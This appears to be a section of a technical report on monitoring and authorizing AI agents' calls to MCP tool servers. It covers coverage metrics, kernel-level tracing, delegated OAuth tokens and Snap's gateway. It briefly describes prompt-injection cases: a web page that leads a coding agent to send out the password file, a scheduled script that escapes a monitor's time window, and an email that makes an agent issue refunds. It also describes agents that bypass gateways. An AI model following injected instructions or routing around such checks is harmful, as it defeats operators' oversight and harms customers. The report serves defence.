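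Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. One let anyone who could connect query more than 5,000 records in a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Servers on laptops can also end up on the internet. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security indexed 15,465 public MCP servers and that some ran on hosts behind consumer tunnels, services that give a program on a private machine a public address. Censys found a server, apparently on a personal laptop, that advertised a full command shell.

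Automated risk scores need more caution than these counts. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) looked for insecure settings in 14,353 servers, and its detector flagged nearly one in ten for unauthenticated network exposure. Only about 71% of such findings were real, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky and the researchers judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Such scores can help reviewers decide which servers to look at first, but they don't show whether anything checks a server's calls.

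### Examining network flow records

A flow record gives a connection's source, destination, ports, times and volume of data, but not its contents. Many companies already collect these records from their routers or cloud networks, so the extra cost is mainly storage and analysis.

An analyst can find calls that skip an MCP gateway by listing every connection to the addresses of known tool servers, then removing those that came from the gateway. At the online shop, this would reveal a connection from the support agent's machine straight to the order server. The analyst can also check the agents' machines for connections to destinations that aren't known tool servers, which may reveal servers the scan missed, including those of outside companies.

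Flow records work on encrypted traffic because they don't depend on its contents. They can't be used to count calls, because one connection can carry thousands. They also miss traffic that stays on one machine. Some networks record only a sample of traffic, so a short connection may not appear.

### Observing processes from the operating system kernel

A program can start another program, open a file or make a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux's eBPF feature can run small monitoring programs inside the kernel whenever this happens, without any change to the agent. In the conference talk *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, Anand recommends recording all three kinds of event. Together, these records reveal stdio servers that aren't listed in any configuration file, as well as programs started by a shell command. Anand says the monitoring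 uses less than 1% of processor time.

These events don't show the tool calls themselves. Ilgayev's *MCPSpy*, an open-source tool, captures them by hooking the kernel functions that read and write data and picking out the MCP messages. For encrypted connections, it hooks the encryption library, where the message is still readable. It records the tool's name and arguments and, for a stdio server, the two processes involved, so it can count individual calls that never reach a network. It needs root privileges and Linux 5.15 or later, and it misses messages that are longer than 16 KB or arrive in several pieces. A `read_attachment` request would normally fit within 16 KB, but the photo it returns might not.

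Connecting a kernel event to the call that caused it is difficult because the event carries a process number instead of a request number. Anand solves this by storing the request number under the server's process and letting every child process inherit it. Anand promises that the server needs no changes, but also has the server write the first request number. Storing only one request number per process could also mix up requests that a process handles at the same time.

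*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead matches events to the model's output. It reads the agent's decrypted exchange with the model, then looks for related activity by the agent or its child processes within 100 to 500 milliseconds. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the chain from fetching the web page to sending the file, and a second language model flagged it as an attack. Across three coding tasks, the monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

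An agent can also write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler then starts the script, so it isn't a child process of the agent, and it runs long after the time window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by attaching a label to each file the agent writes and passing that label to any program that later opens the file. It traced two cases back to the original request: a scheduled attack, and an instruction that one session had left in a file for another. The slowdown was 4.5% to 8%. Those two cases are the only evidence so far, and the researchers haven't measured how often the labels are wrong.

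Anand's claim that the kernel "sees everything" is too strong. A function like `check_return_window` may not cause any kernel event that these tools record, and the connection that `send_email` opens doesn't identify the tool. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) also warns that eBPF was intended for networking and debugging, not security monitoring. Besides using processor time, these tools require someone to install a highly privileged program on every machine. If that program reads decrypted messages, it will collect customers' data that the company then has to protect.

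### Calculating coverage

Once a company knows where its calls go, it can measure how many of them are checked. Coverage is the share of executed calls for which an authorization decision was made:

```
coverage = executed calls with a matching authorization decision
           -----------------------------------------------------
                            all executed calls
```

The decision may come from a gateway, a server or the agent's runtime. A call that an enforcement point blocked never ran, so it belongs in neither number. If a call ran despite a "deny" decision, it counts as covered, but the enforcement point has failed and the company should report the case separately. Matching works best when both logs include the same request identifier.

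The total number of calls has to come from the target service or the host that ran the calls. A gateway's log leaves out calls that skip the gateway, so coverage calculated from it would always be close to 100%. Looking for errors doesn't help find the missing calls either. Wiz points out that an attacker's call through an open MCP server looks almost the same as a legitimate one, because the server uses its usual credential and the system behind it accepts the request. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and the target service's log needs roughly the same information.

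Suppose an orders service logs 50,000 executed calls in a day, and 41,000 of them match an authorization decision. Coverage is 41,000 / 50,000, or 82%. To find out where the other 9,000 came from, an analyst groups them by source identity (the numbers are invented):

| Source identity | Unmatched calls | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent's service account | 6,200 | Direct connection, using an internal address in the agent's code |
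| Stock agent's service account | 1,900 | Jobs from a message queue |
| Developers' personal tokens | 650 | Stdio servers on laptops |
| No usable identity | 250 | Unknown |

The flow records and configuration files can then confirm each route. Sending the support agent's calls through a check would raise coverage to 94.4%. If several agents share one service account, as is common, their calls fall into one group, and the analyst has to separate them by source address or process. Some unmatched calls may have been checked, but a log lost the entry or recorded a different identifier, so it is worth tracing a few from each group by hand before changing anything.

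A single percentage can also hide poor coverage of the calls that matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the day's calls were to `update_order` and 1,100 of those had no decision. Coverage for changes to orders would be 45%, even though coverage for the whole service is 82%. The company should calculate coverage separately for each tool, or at least for reads and writes.

The orders service can undercount too. If an agent has the database password, it can change an order without calling the service, and only the database's log will show the change. So the count should be taken as close to the protected data as possible.

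### Estimating coverage from a sample

If the logs share no identifier, a person has to match calls to decisions by comparing times and arguments, which may be impractical for every call. A random sample can still put an upper limit on the share of calls with no matching decision. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn calls all have one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So if the shop fixes its routes, draws 3,000 calls at random and finds a decision for every one, it can be 95% confident that the unmatched share is below about 0.1%.

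On a day with 50,000 calls, that limit still allows about 50 unchecked ones. *Same Name, Different Server* reports a similar limit for tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description. Its detector found none in any of the 14,353 servers, which put the upper limit at 0.027%. That calculation used a slightly more cautious formula, which would give 0.13% for a sample of 3,000. With either formula, the limit applies only to what the method can recognize, so finding no unchecked calls in a sample proves very little if the analyst matched calls to the wrong decisions.

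The sample must also be random across the whole period and all callers. Even then, it can miss a small source of unchecked calls. If a nightly job makes 20 unchecked calls out of the day's 50,000 calls, a random sample of 3,000 has roughly a 30% chance of containing none of them. Drawing some calls from every source identity reduces this risk.

### Calls that touch only local files

The 82% applies only to the orders service. A call to `read_attachment` involves only the stdio server and a file on the same machine, so no other service's log contains it. Even if the shop measured 100% coverage for every service it runs, calls like this could still run unchecked.

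Counting these calls can lower coverage considerably. If the shop's agents also make 30,000 calls a day to stdio servers that check nothing, coverage falls from 82% to about 51%, because only 41,000 of the 80,000 executed calls are checked.

The company has to count these calls on the host. For a stdio server, a tool like MCPSpy can count the `tools/call` messages. File openings can't replace this count, because one call may open dozens of files and a program also opens many for its own purposes. If the tool is a function inside the agent's process, there is no message to count, and the only direct record is the runtime's own log, which comes from the same process the company is trying to check. Kernel records of file openings can at least contradict that log, for instance by showing that the agent opened a customer's file at a time when the log has no tool call.

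## Establishing who is calling and on whose behalf

A call counts toward coverage whenever some component made a decision about it, even if that decision concerned the wrong caller. For example, a refund agent might confirm that the support agent is allowed to request refunds without establishing which customer wants the money. A proper check must identify both the program making the call and the person it is working for, but internal systems often keep track of only the program.

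### How a chain of calls loses the user

Many companies authenticate internal calls one pair of services at a time. When service A calls service B, A presents its own credential. When B then calls service C, B presents its own, so C can identify B but not A or the person who made the original request.

Snap's *MCP Gateway*, which describes how employees' agents reach internal tools, reports two cases from early tests. In one, an MCP server worked on an engineer's machine, but the call through a central gateway failed as forbidden because the receiving service identified the caller as the MCP server's service account instead of the engineer. In the other, an agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) for an engineer, and the agent's GitHub app appeared as the author.

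Somebody noticed the problem because the call was refused. If the service account had been allowed to do everything, the call would have succeeded under the wrong identity, and probably nobody would have checked the logs. The online shop has the same problem with refunds. The customer contacts the support agent, which sends a refund request to the refund agent, and the refund agent calls a payments service. If each pair authenticates separately, the payments service can identify only the refund agent.

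The customer's identity has to be passed in something the support agent's model can't write, such as a signed token. The model writes the text of the refund task after reading a message that the customer controls, so someone could have manipulated a customer number in that text, like any other argument.

### The refund agent as a confused deputy

Suppose a dishonest customer logs in to their own account, reports a broken coffee machine, gives a stranger's order number and asks for a $120 refund as store credit. The API gateway correctly confirms the login. The support agent looks up the order with a service account that can read every order, finds a $120 coffee machine and asks the refund agent to pay. The refund agent correctly confirms that the request came from the support agent, which may request refunds, and issues the credit to the wrong customer.

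Both agents were confused deputies here, since they used their own authority for a customer who had no rights over that order. The attack needed only a wrong order number, not hidden instructions. An ordinary refund form can have the same flaw, and programmers fix it by taking the customer's identity from the login session instead of the form. Similarly, the refund agent, or a service behind it, has to compare the order's owner with a customer identity it can verify.

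A verified identity doesn't prevent every attack of this kind. Suppose a store manager asks an agent to summarize customers' emails, and one email contains an instruction to issue refunds. If the agent follows it, the agent is acting for the manager, who is allowed to issue refunds. A token naming the manager and the agent would be accurate but wouldn't show that the instruction came from the email. Passing the user's identity along limits an attacker to what the user and the agent may do, which here includes issuing refunds, so the store still needs rules about which refunds are acceptable.

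### Four credentials an agent can present

The simplest choice is a service account that several agents share, which was also the most common answer in Baron's survey. With a shared account, the receiving service can't tell the agents apart, and the company can't block one agent without blocking the others.

Giving each agent its own workload identity fixes that. The agent usually proves its identity through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. This works well for an agent that doesn't act for a particular user, such as one that counts stock every night. But the support agent's workload identity doesn't show which customer it is acting for.

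A developer can instead pass the user's own token along. The receiving service can then apply the user's rights, but it can't distinguish the user from the agent. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* gives the example of an employee called Joe, whose agent changes tickets it shouldn't while Joe closes others by hand the same afternoon. The ticketing system records all the changes under Joe's name, so nobody can easily tell which ones to undo. Cloudflare was announcing a product that addresses this, but the problem would be the same with any vendor's tools. Every program that receives the token can also use it elsewhere. And because the token was meant for the support agent, the refund agent can accept it only by ignoring its audience.

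The remaining option is a delegated token, which names both the user and the agent.

| Credential | What the refund agent can establish | Cutting off one agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | One of several agents is calling | Stops the others too | Neither the agent nor the customer is known |
| Agent's workload identity | The support agent is calling | Easy | The customer is unknown |
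| User's token, passed along | The customer, or a program acting as the customer | Stops the customer too | Any recipient can reuse it, and logs can't separate agent from user |
| Delegated token | The support agent is calling for this customer | Easy | Needs a service to issue the tokens, and receivers that check both names |

An agent can call some servers as the employee and others as itself. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a design that makes this choice separately for each server. One query runs with a token issued on the employee's behalf, while the agent uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The backend sends email itself, after an approval.

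### A refund request through two token exchanges

Token exchange is the standard way to get a delegated token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If an agent impersonates a user, the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user. If the user delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both.

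To exchange tokens, the caller sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and an actor token, which identifies the caller itself. It also specifies the target service (the audience) and the requested permissions (the scope). The authorization server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.

In the shop, the customer's app first gets a token for the support agent. To request the refund, the support agent exchanges it. The names here are invented, and the request leaves out the fields that give each token's format:

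```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (the customer's token)
actor_token   = (the support agent's own token)
audience      = refund-agent
scope         = orders.read refunds.request
```

The refund agent makes a similar exchange before it calls the payments service. It sends the token it has just received as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. The fields change as follows:

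| Token | Subject (`sub`) | Actor (`act`) | Audience (`aud`) | Scope (`scope`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's app to support agent | `customer-7731` | None | `support-agent` | `orders.read orders.update refunds.request` |
| Support agent to refund agent | `customer-7731` | `support-agent` | `refund-agent` | `orders.read refunds.request` |
| Refund agent to payments service | `customer-7731` | `refund-agent`, with `support-agent` nested inside | `payments` | `refunds.request` |

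Leaving out the issuer and the times, the contents of the token that reaches the payments service are:

```json
{"sub": "customer-7731",
 "aud": "payments",
 "scope": "refunds.request",
 "act": {"sub": "refund-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}}}
```

The token's subject is the customer at every hop, so the payments service can check whether that customer owns the order and refuse the request if not. The audience changes at each hop, so the orders service should reject a stolen token that was issued for the payments service.

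The nested actor records that the support agent was involved earlier, but the specification treats earlier actors as information only. The payments service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's top-level fields, so it may consider the customer and the refund agent but not the support agent. If the shop wants to restrict what the support agent can ask for, it must do so earlier, when the authorization server handles the support agent's exchange or when the refund agent receives the request.

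The authorization server also has to decide who may act for whom. The customer's token can carry a `may_act` field naming the support agent as a permitted actor. The server should also authenticate the program making the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for more tokens. A caller that names several audiences and scopes is asking for every scope at every audience, so requesting a separate token for each service is safer.

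The OAuth 2.0 token exchange standard permits nested actors but has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain of actors over successive exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). That draft proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain a recipient can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a related inconsistency in how different kinds of token represent a delegated actor. A company that runs one authorization server can set its own rules, but two companies whose agents call each other would have to agree on them.

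### Why permissions should only shrink

In the example, the scope narrows from three permissions to two to one. Suppose the shop doesn't let the support agent export customer records, but the refund agent can get `customers.export` when it exchanges the token. An attacker who manipulates the support agent can then have it request the export from the refund agent, which makes the restriction on the support agent worthless.

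Reducing permissions along the chain prevents this. If *U* is the set of things the customer may do, and *S* and *R* are the sets that the shop allows the two agents when they act for customers, the payments service should receive a token for at most *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *R*, the permissions in all three sets. This also makes a chain much easier to review, since nothing later in the chain can exceed what the first token allowed. The scope is especially important because the payments service may not consider the support agent, so any limit on that agent has no effect there unless the token's top-level fields reflect it.

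Jones and colleagues recommend using the scope to limit abuse, but token exchange doesn't enforce this by itself. The authorization server's policy determines what a new token contains, so a badly configured server could issue a token broader than the original.

A customer can request a refund but can't take money out of the shop's bank account, so paying the refund requires more authority than the customer has. The token never has to contain more than the customer's permission to make the request. The payments service checks the request against its own rules, and only then pays with a bank credential that neither agent receives.

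### Transaction tokens

Exchanging a token at every hop requires a call to the authorization server each time. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes an alternative for calls inside one company. A component at the edge, such as the API gateway, exchanges the incoming access token once for a transaction token, which the internal services then pass along unchanged. The transaction token contains the user's identity, the program that requested the token, the purpose, and details that must stay fixed during the transaction, such as the order number and amount for a refund.

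The draft requires the service that issues the tokens to keep the scope equal to or narrower than that of the original token, and to reject the request if it can't determine the original scope. A service can request a replacement token during the transaction, but the replacement can't expand what the token permits or name a different user. The token lasts for minutes at most. Services may not use it to authenticate themselves, so they still need a workload identity.

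It also carries a transaction number that every service can log. This would help the shop measure coverage, because an analyst could search one transaction for a matching decision instead of comparing times and arguments.

Agents don't fit the design perfectly. In a conventional application, the incoming request contains the details that should stay fixed. But a customer's complaint may not mention $120, and the support agent's model decides to request a refund only after several other calls. The support agent could request a transaction token at that point, since the draft allows internal programs to start a transaction. The model would then supply the order number and the amount, so the token would protect those values from later changes but wouldn't show that they were correct.

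A stolen transaction token poses a similar problem. It is valid at every service in the company's trust domain (the group of systems under one set of security policies), so a thief could use it at any of them until it expires. The draft suggests a service could reject any transaction number it has already received. That would break the refund, because the support agent calls the same remote MCP server twice in one transaction, first for `get_order` and then for `update_order`.

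Because services pass the token along unchanged, it also doesn't record which agents handled it. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the `act` field from token exchange. Raut's May version and McGuinness' April version both reached their expiry dates in November 2026. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless someone revises them, so neither is ready to build on yet.

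The main transaction token draft, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, is further along. Its eleventh revision appeared on July 30, 2026. By August 21, the draft had reached consensus in its working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The group planned to submit it for the next stage of approval in December. A company that adopts it now should expect some changes.

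### Enterprise-managed authorization for MCP

Under the standard MCP procedure, each employee logs in to each server and approves access separately. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts cause "consent fatigue", where people approve requests without reading them. The procedure is also a poor way to apply company policy, because access depends on what each employee approves. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool.

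Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), was declared stable in June 2026. It lets a company control access to MCP servers through its identity provider, the system that employees log in to. An administrator chooses which servers each group or role may use. When an employee logs in, the MCP client gets a signed grant from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The employee sees no consent screen for individual servers.

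Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic supports it in Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft supports it in Visual Studio Code. The first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. On November 10, Okta announced that its agent products would also work with identities kept at other compatible providers, such as Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The extension is stable, but it builds on a grant format that is still an IETF draft, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

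The delay seems to be small. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) describes tests of Okta's version of this procedure with AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The procedure added about 0.6 seconds to a roughly 30-second request. AI agents wrote this article, so the number needs confirmation, but even a delay several times longer would be tolerable for most agents.

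With the extension, the identity provider decides only whether an employee may use a server. The server must still decide whether the employee may call `update_order` on a particular order. The extension works through employees' logins, so it wouldn't help with the shop's customers, and stdio servers don't use this token procedure. It is most useful for employees' coding agents and office assistants that connect to many remote servers.

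### Snap's gateway in 2026

Snap has combined most of these ideas in a working system. In November 2025, the company demonstrated a workflow that took a ticket from the task tracker Jira and opened a pull request on GitHub in about seven minutes. At first, employees reached MCP servers through a proxy on their own machines, and most of the servers also had to run there, in containers. Logins for services such as Jira and Slack expired about once a day. This setup became hard to manage with more than ten servers, so Snap moved to a central MCP gateway. The container software company Docker built the gateway's core, and Snap connected it to its own service mesh.

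By October 2026, the gateway handled calls to more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, employees and Casper, an agent that works on their behalf, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. Automated programs with service accounts make several million more a week, roughly 10 million according to Snap's chart.

Each agent at Snap has its own machine identity, starts with a set of read-only permissions, and needs a grant for anything else. For a destructive tool, both the agent's team and the tool's owner must approve the grant. This makes sense because the agent's team understands why the agent needs the tool, while the owner understands what the tool can damage. Requiring both approvals also keeps each team from assuming that the other has made the decision.

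When an agent acts for someone, it presents an Agent Attestation Token that identifies both the calling agent and the original requester, which may be a person or another agent. Snap lets only a few trusted services, including Casper, obtain tokens in someone else's name, and they must first verify the requester's identity. For example, when an employee asks Casper for something in Slack, the system checks Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before it issues the token. If any agent could name any requester, the token would be no more trustworthy than a customer number in the text of a task.

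The gateway reads the token and checks access with Snap's authorization service. For restricted tools, both the person and the agent must have access. If a tool belongs to one team, the gateway denies a call made for someone outside that team, even if the agent has permission to use the tool. It also denies the call if the agent lacks a grant for the tool, however broad the person's access is. The gateway logs tool calls, authorizations and denials, and attributes each call to the original requester.

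If the online shop used this rule, the dishonest customer's request would fail as long as the customer's policy covered individual orders. A policy that let any customer use the refund tool would allow the request.

Snap keeps credentials for outside services such as Jira in a separate system called the Auth Translation Service, which its security team owns. Neither the gateway nor the MCP servers store them. An employee logs in once, and the Auth Translation Service renews the credential where the provider allows it. When an MCP server calls an outside service, the call goes through it, and it adds the employee's credential. Internal services receive the Agent Attestation Token instead. Snap considered storing the credentials in the gateway, but that would have meant duplicating the existing service.

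The system seems easy to extend. A data platform team created a new MCP server this summer and had it running on the gateway and accessible to Casper within a week. Agents don't need to be integrated separately, but the server's owner must opt in before Casper can use it.

The rule about checking both identities covers only a minority of calls. Most agents at Snap act as themselves, and only Casper and a short list of others may act for a person. Service accounts make 10 million calls a week, while people and Casper make 1.6 million, so only about one call in seven could involve a person's identity. For the rest, protection depends on each account's own permissions. These volumes show that the design can handle heavy use, but not how many improper calls it has stopped.

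### Withholding credentials from the agent

An agent that bypasses the gateway still needs a credential to use a service that checks for one. If the payments service rejects every request without a valid credential and the support agent doesn't have one, the agent's direct calls fail, whether they use an address in its code, a shell script or a sub-agent. Withholding the credential works even on routes that nobody has found, whereas blocking routes on the network requires finding them all first.

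The agent still needs to call services, so a credential broker holds the credential for it. The agent sends the broker its own identity and the proposed call. After an enforcement point allows the call, the broker adds the credential, sends the call to the service and returns only the result. Snap's Auth Translation Service does this for outside services. The AgentCore design that Le Fil IA describes also keeps credentials out of the agent's code.

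In RedMonk's *Access Control for Agentic Software Development with Bobby DeSimone* (2026), DeSimone argues that MCP will win out over command-line programs because keeping credentials out of an agent's sandbox is much easier with MCP. He runs Pomerium, which sells access control for this purpose, but the technical point is sound. A command-line program normally runs on the agent's machine and reads its key there, so the agent can usually read the key too. With a remote MCP server, the key can stay off that machine.

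This control fails if the agent can find a credential elsewhere, such as a key in an environment variable, a developer's token in a configuration file or a database password in a script, and use it to call the service directly. The service must also require a credential, which many public MCP servers don't. The broker must check each call as well. If it adds a powerful credential to whatever it receives, it becomes a confused deputy itself, and the unchecked call goes through the broker instead.

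Delegated tokens need care for the same reason. In the refund example, the support agent holds a token that the refund agent accepts, so it can contact the refund agent without going through an MCP gateway. If the shop wants every request to use the gateway, it can give the support agent tokens whose only audience is the gateway. The gateway then checks each request and exchanges the token for one the refund agent accepts.

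Withholding credentials does nothing for calls that don't need any, such as a `read_attachment` call that opens a local file.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

When an employee leaves or an agent misbehaves, the company needs to withdraw access quickly. How quickly it can do so depends on how services validate tokens. A service can check a token's signature and expiry time itself, which is fast but doesn't detect a revoked token. Or it can ask the authorization server whether the token is still valid, which adds a network trip to every call.

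Many developers compromise by caching the authorization server's answer. With a 60-second cache, a service doesn't recheck a token for 60 seconds after confirming it, so a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make up to 600 calls with the revoked token in that time. Developers use the cache because, for that agent, it eliminates 599 of every 600 queries to the authorization server.

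Token exchange can make the delay much longer. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the old token doesn't normally revoke the new one. Suppose the shop revokes the customer's token, but the authorization server relies on a 60-second cache and every new token lasts five minutes. In the worst case:

| Time after revocation | Event |
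|---|---|
| 1 minute | The support agent exchanges the customer's token just before the cached answer expires |
| 6 minutes | The refund agent exchanges the resulting token just before that expires |
| 11 minutes | The token for the payments service expires |

A revoked token could therefore lead to a payment almost 11 minutes later. If the authorization server never lets a new token outlast the one it replaces, the maximum delay in this example drops to six minutes or less, depending on when the customer's token was due to expire. The transaction token draft, however, allows a transaction token to outlast the token it came from if the company's policy permits. The company could also build a way to pass revocations on to derived tokens, but that isn't part of the token exchange standard.

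In tests Le Fil IA reports, Okta refused new requests about one second after an administrator removed a user's access to the agent. Tokens it had already issued took up to five minutes to expire, so a dashboard could show that access had ended while the agent was still making calls.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions applies here, but a company can still cache some answers. The shop could cache answers for `get_order` and check with the authorization server for every payment or change to an order. Only a few of the refund's ten calls would be slower, and those are the calls where a late revocation could do the most damage.

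### NIST's concept paper and planned project

No official guide yet shows how to put these pieces together. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper published in February, mostly asks questions. Several of them concern the problems in the refund example:

- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or should it last only for one task?
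- How should companies issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can an agent have the least privilege it needs if nobody can fully predict its actions?
- How should an agent show that it is acting on someone's behalf, and how can its identity be tied to that person's?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how can a company tell whether the user may see the result?
- How can logs of an agent's actions resist tampering and lead back to a person's authorization?

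NIST is considering existing standards for the project, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE. It is also considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies as a graph of users, objects and attributes. The project would cover agents that work inside a company, such as office assistants, security agents and coding agents. It would initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't cover a customer's own agent asking the shop for a refund.

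The comment period ended on April 2, 2026. NIST aims to produce a practice guide with example systems that it builds in its laboratory from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. Companies deploying agents now will therefore have to make most of these choices before the guide exists.

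## Checking calls to MCP servers

A token that names the customer and the agent provides no protection unless some component reads it and decides whether to run the call. For a remote MCP server, this can be the server itself or an MCP gateway in front of it. The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP has detailed rules for how servers validate tokens and makes each call easier for a gateway to read, but it doesn't specify whether the server or the gateway should decide.

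### Authorization rules in the July 2026 revision

Authorization remains optional in MCP. A server that supports it over HTTP acts as an OAuth resource server, validating access tokens issued by an authorization server, such as the company's identity provider. The November 2025 revision of MCP already described these roles (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The Model Context Protocol requires the client to attach its token to every HTTP request and the server to respond to an invalid or expired token with status 401. The server must also verify that it is the token's audience and reject tokens meant for any other server. Suppose the shop's order server accepted every valid token from the company's identity provider. Anyone who took over a less important server, such as one that books meeting rooms, could then collect the tokens employees send it and use them to read orders.

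To get a token with the right audience, the client must put the server's address in the `resource` field of each token request. Some authorization servers don't support this field, so a company should confirm that its own does. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to another service. If the order server needs data from a warehouse system, it must get a separate token for that system, for example by token exchange.

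Stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment. The authorization rules define no check for individual calls to these servers, so the agent's runtime or a wrapper around the server has to check them.

A local server that listens on a port falls under the HTTP rules. It must validate the `Origin` header, which browsers use to identify the website behind a request, and respond with 403 if the value is wrong. This blocks DNS rebinding. But the rule applies only when the header is present, and other programs on the machine can omit it, so the server still needs to require a token to keep them out.

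### One call from refusal to extra permission

Suppose an employee of the online shop asks a desktop assistant to look up order 48213. The assistant has never used the shop's order server and has no token for it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a similar request for a board presentation. The names and addresses in this example are invented.

The assistant first sends the call without a token. The server refuses it, and the response contains the address of a metadata file and the scope that the call needs:

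```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://orders.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="orders.read"
```

The metadata file lists the authorization servers that the order server trusts. The assistant picks one and fetches a second file with that server's login and token addresses. The assistant also needs a client ID. The July revision favors an ID that is itself a web address, where the authorization server can fetch a description of the assistant, because this works even if the assistant and that server have never dealt with each other. An administrator can also register the assistant in advance. The revision deprecates the older method, in which clients registered themselves automatically.

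Next, the assistant opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. The request includes the scope `orders.read`, the order server's address in the `resource` field, and the hash of a random secret that only the assistant knows. The employee logs in and approves. The browser returns a one-time code to the assistant, usually with the name of the authorization server that issued it.

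Since July, the assistant has had to compare that name, when it is present, with the one it recorded earlier. Without this comparison, an attacker who controls one authorization server could trick the assistant into handing over a code issued by another. According to Model Context Protocol, this attack is more likely with MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

The assistant trades the code for a token. It has to send the random secret too, so a thief who intercepted only the code couldn't use it. Then it repeats the original call, which now looks like this (leaving out some metadata):

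```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_order

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213"}}}
```

The order server checks that the token comes from an authorization server it trusts, hasn't expired, has the order server as its audience, and has a scope that covers `get_order`. If so, the server runs the tool and returns the order.

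Now the employee asks the assistant to correct the delivery address. This takes `update_order`, but the token only covers reading. The server should respond with 403 and the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="orders.update",
  resource_metadata="https://orders.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The assistant requests a new token for both scopes, because a token for `orders.update` alone would no longer let it read orders. The employee may have to approve again. The assistant then retries the call and should give up after a few failures.

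Under this procedure, an agent that only reads orders never holds permission to change one. But the extra approval is useful only if someone considers the request. Dissanayaka, who works for the identity software company WSO2, notes that OAuth can establish that a grant is valid but not that the agent should have requested it. If a malicious email leads the assistant to call `update_order`, the employee sees an ordinary request from a familiar program and may well approve it. An agent that works without a user has nobody to ask for approval. The specification allows such an agent to request the extra scope anyway or to abort, and aborting seems safer for any tool that changes data.

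A scope also covers a kind of action rather than a particular record, so the server still has to check which orders this employee may change.

### Headers that let a proxy decide

Before July, a gateway had to parse the JSON body of each message to find out which tool the agent was calling. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires clients to copy the most important fields into HTTP headers:

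| Header | Contents | Present on |
|---|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The protocol revision | Every request |
| `Mcp-Method` | The type of request, such as `tools/call` | Every request |
| `Mcp-Name` | The tool's name, or the address of a resource | Tool calls, resource reads and prompt requests |
| `Mcp-Param-` plus a name | One argument that the server's developer chose to expose | Tool calls that include that argument |

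To expose an argument, the developer adds an `x-mcp-header` entry to that argument in the tool's schema. If the shop did this for the `status` argument of `update_order`, a call to mark an order as refunded would carry the header `Mcp-Param-Status: refunded`. The gateway could then let the support agent set the status to `refunded` but not to `cancelled`.

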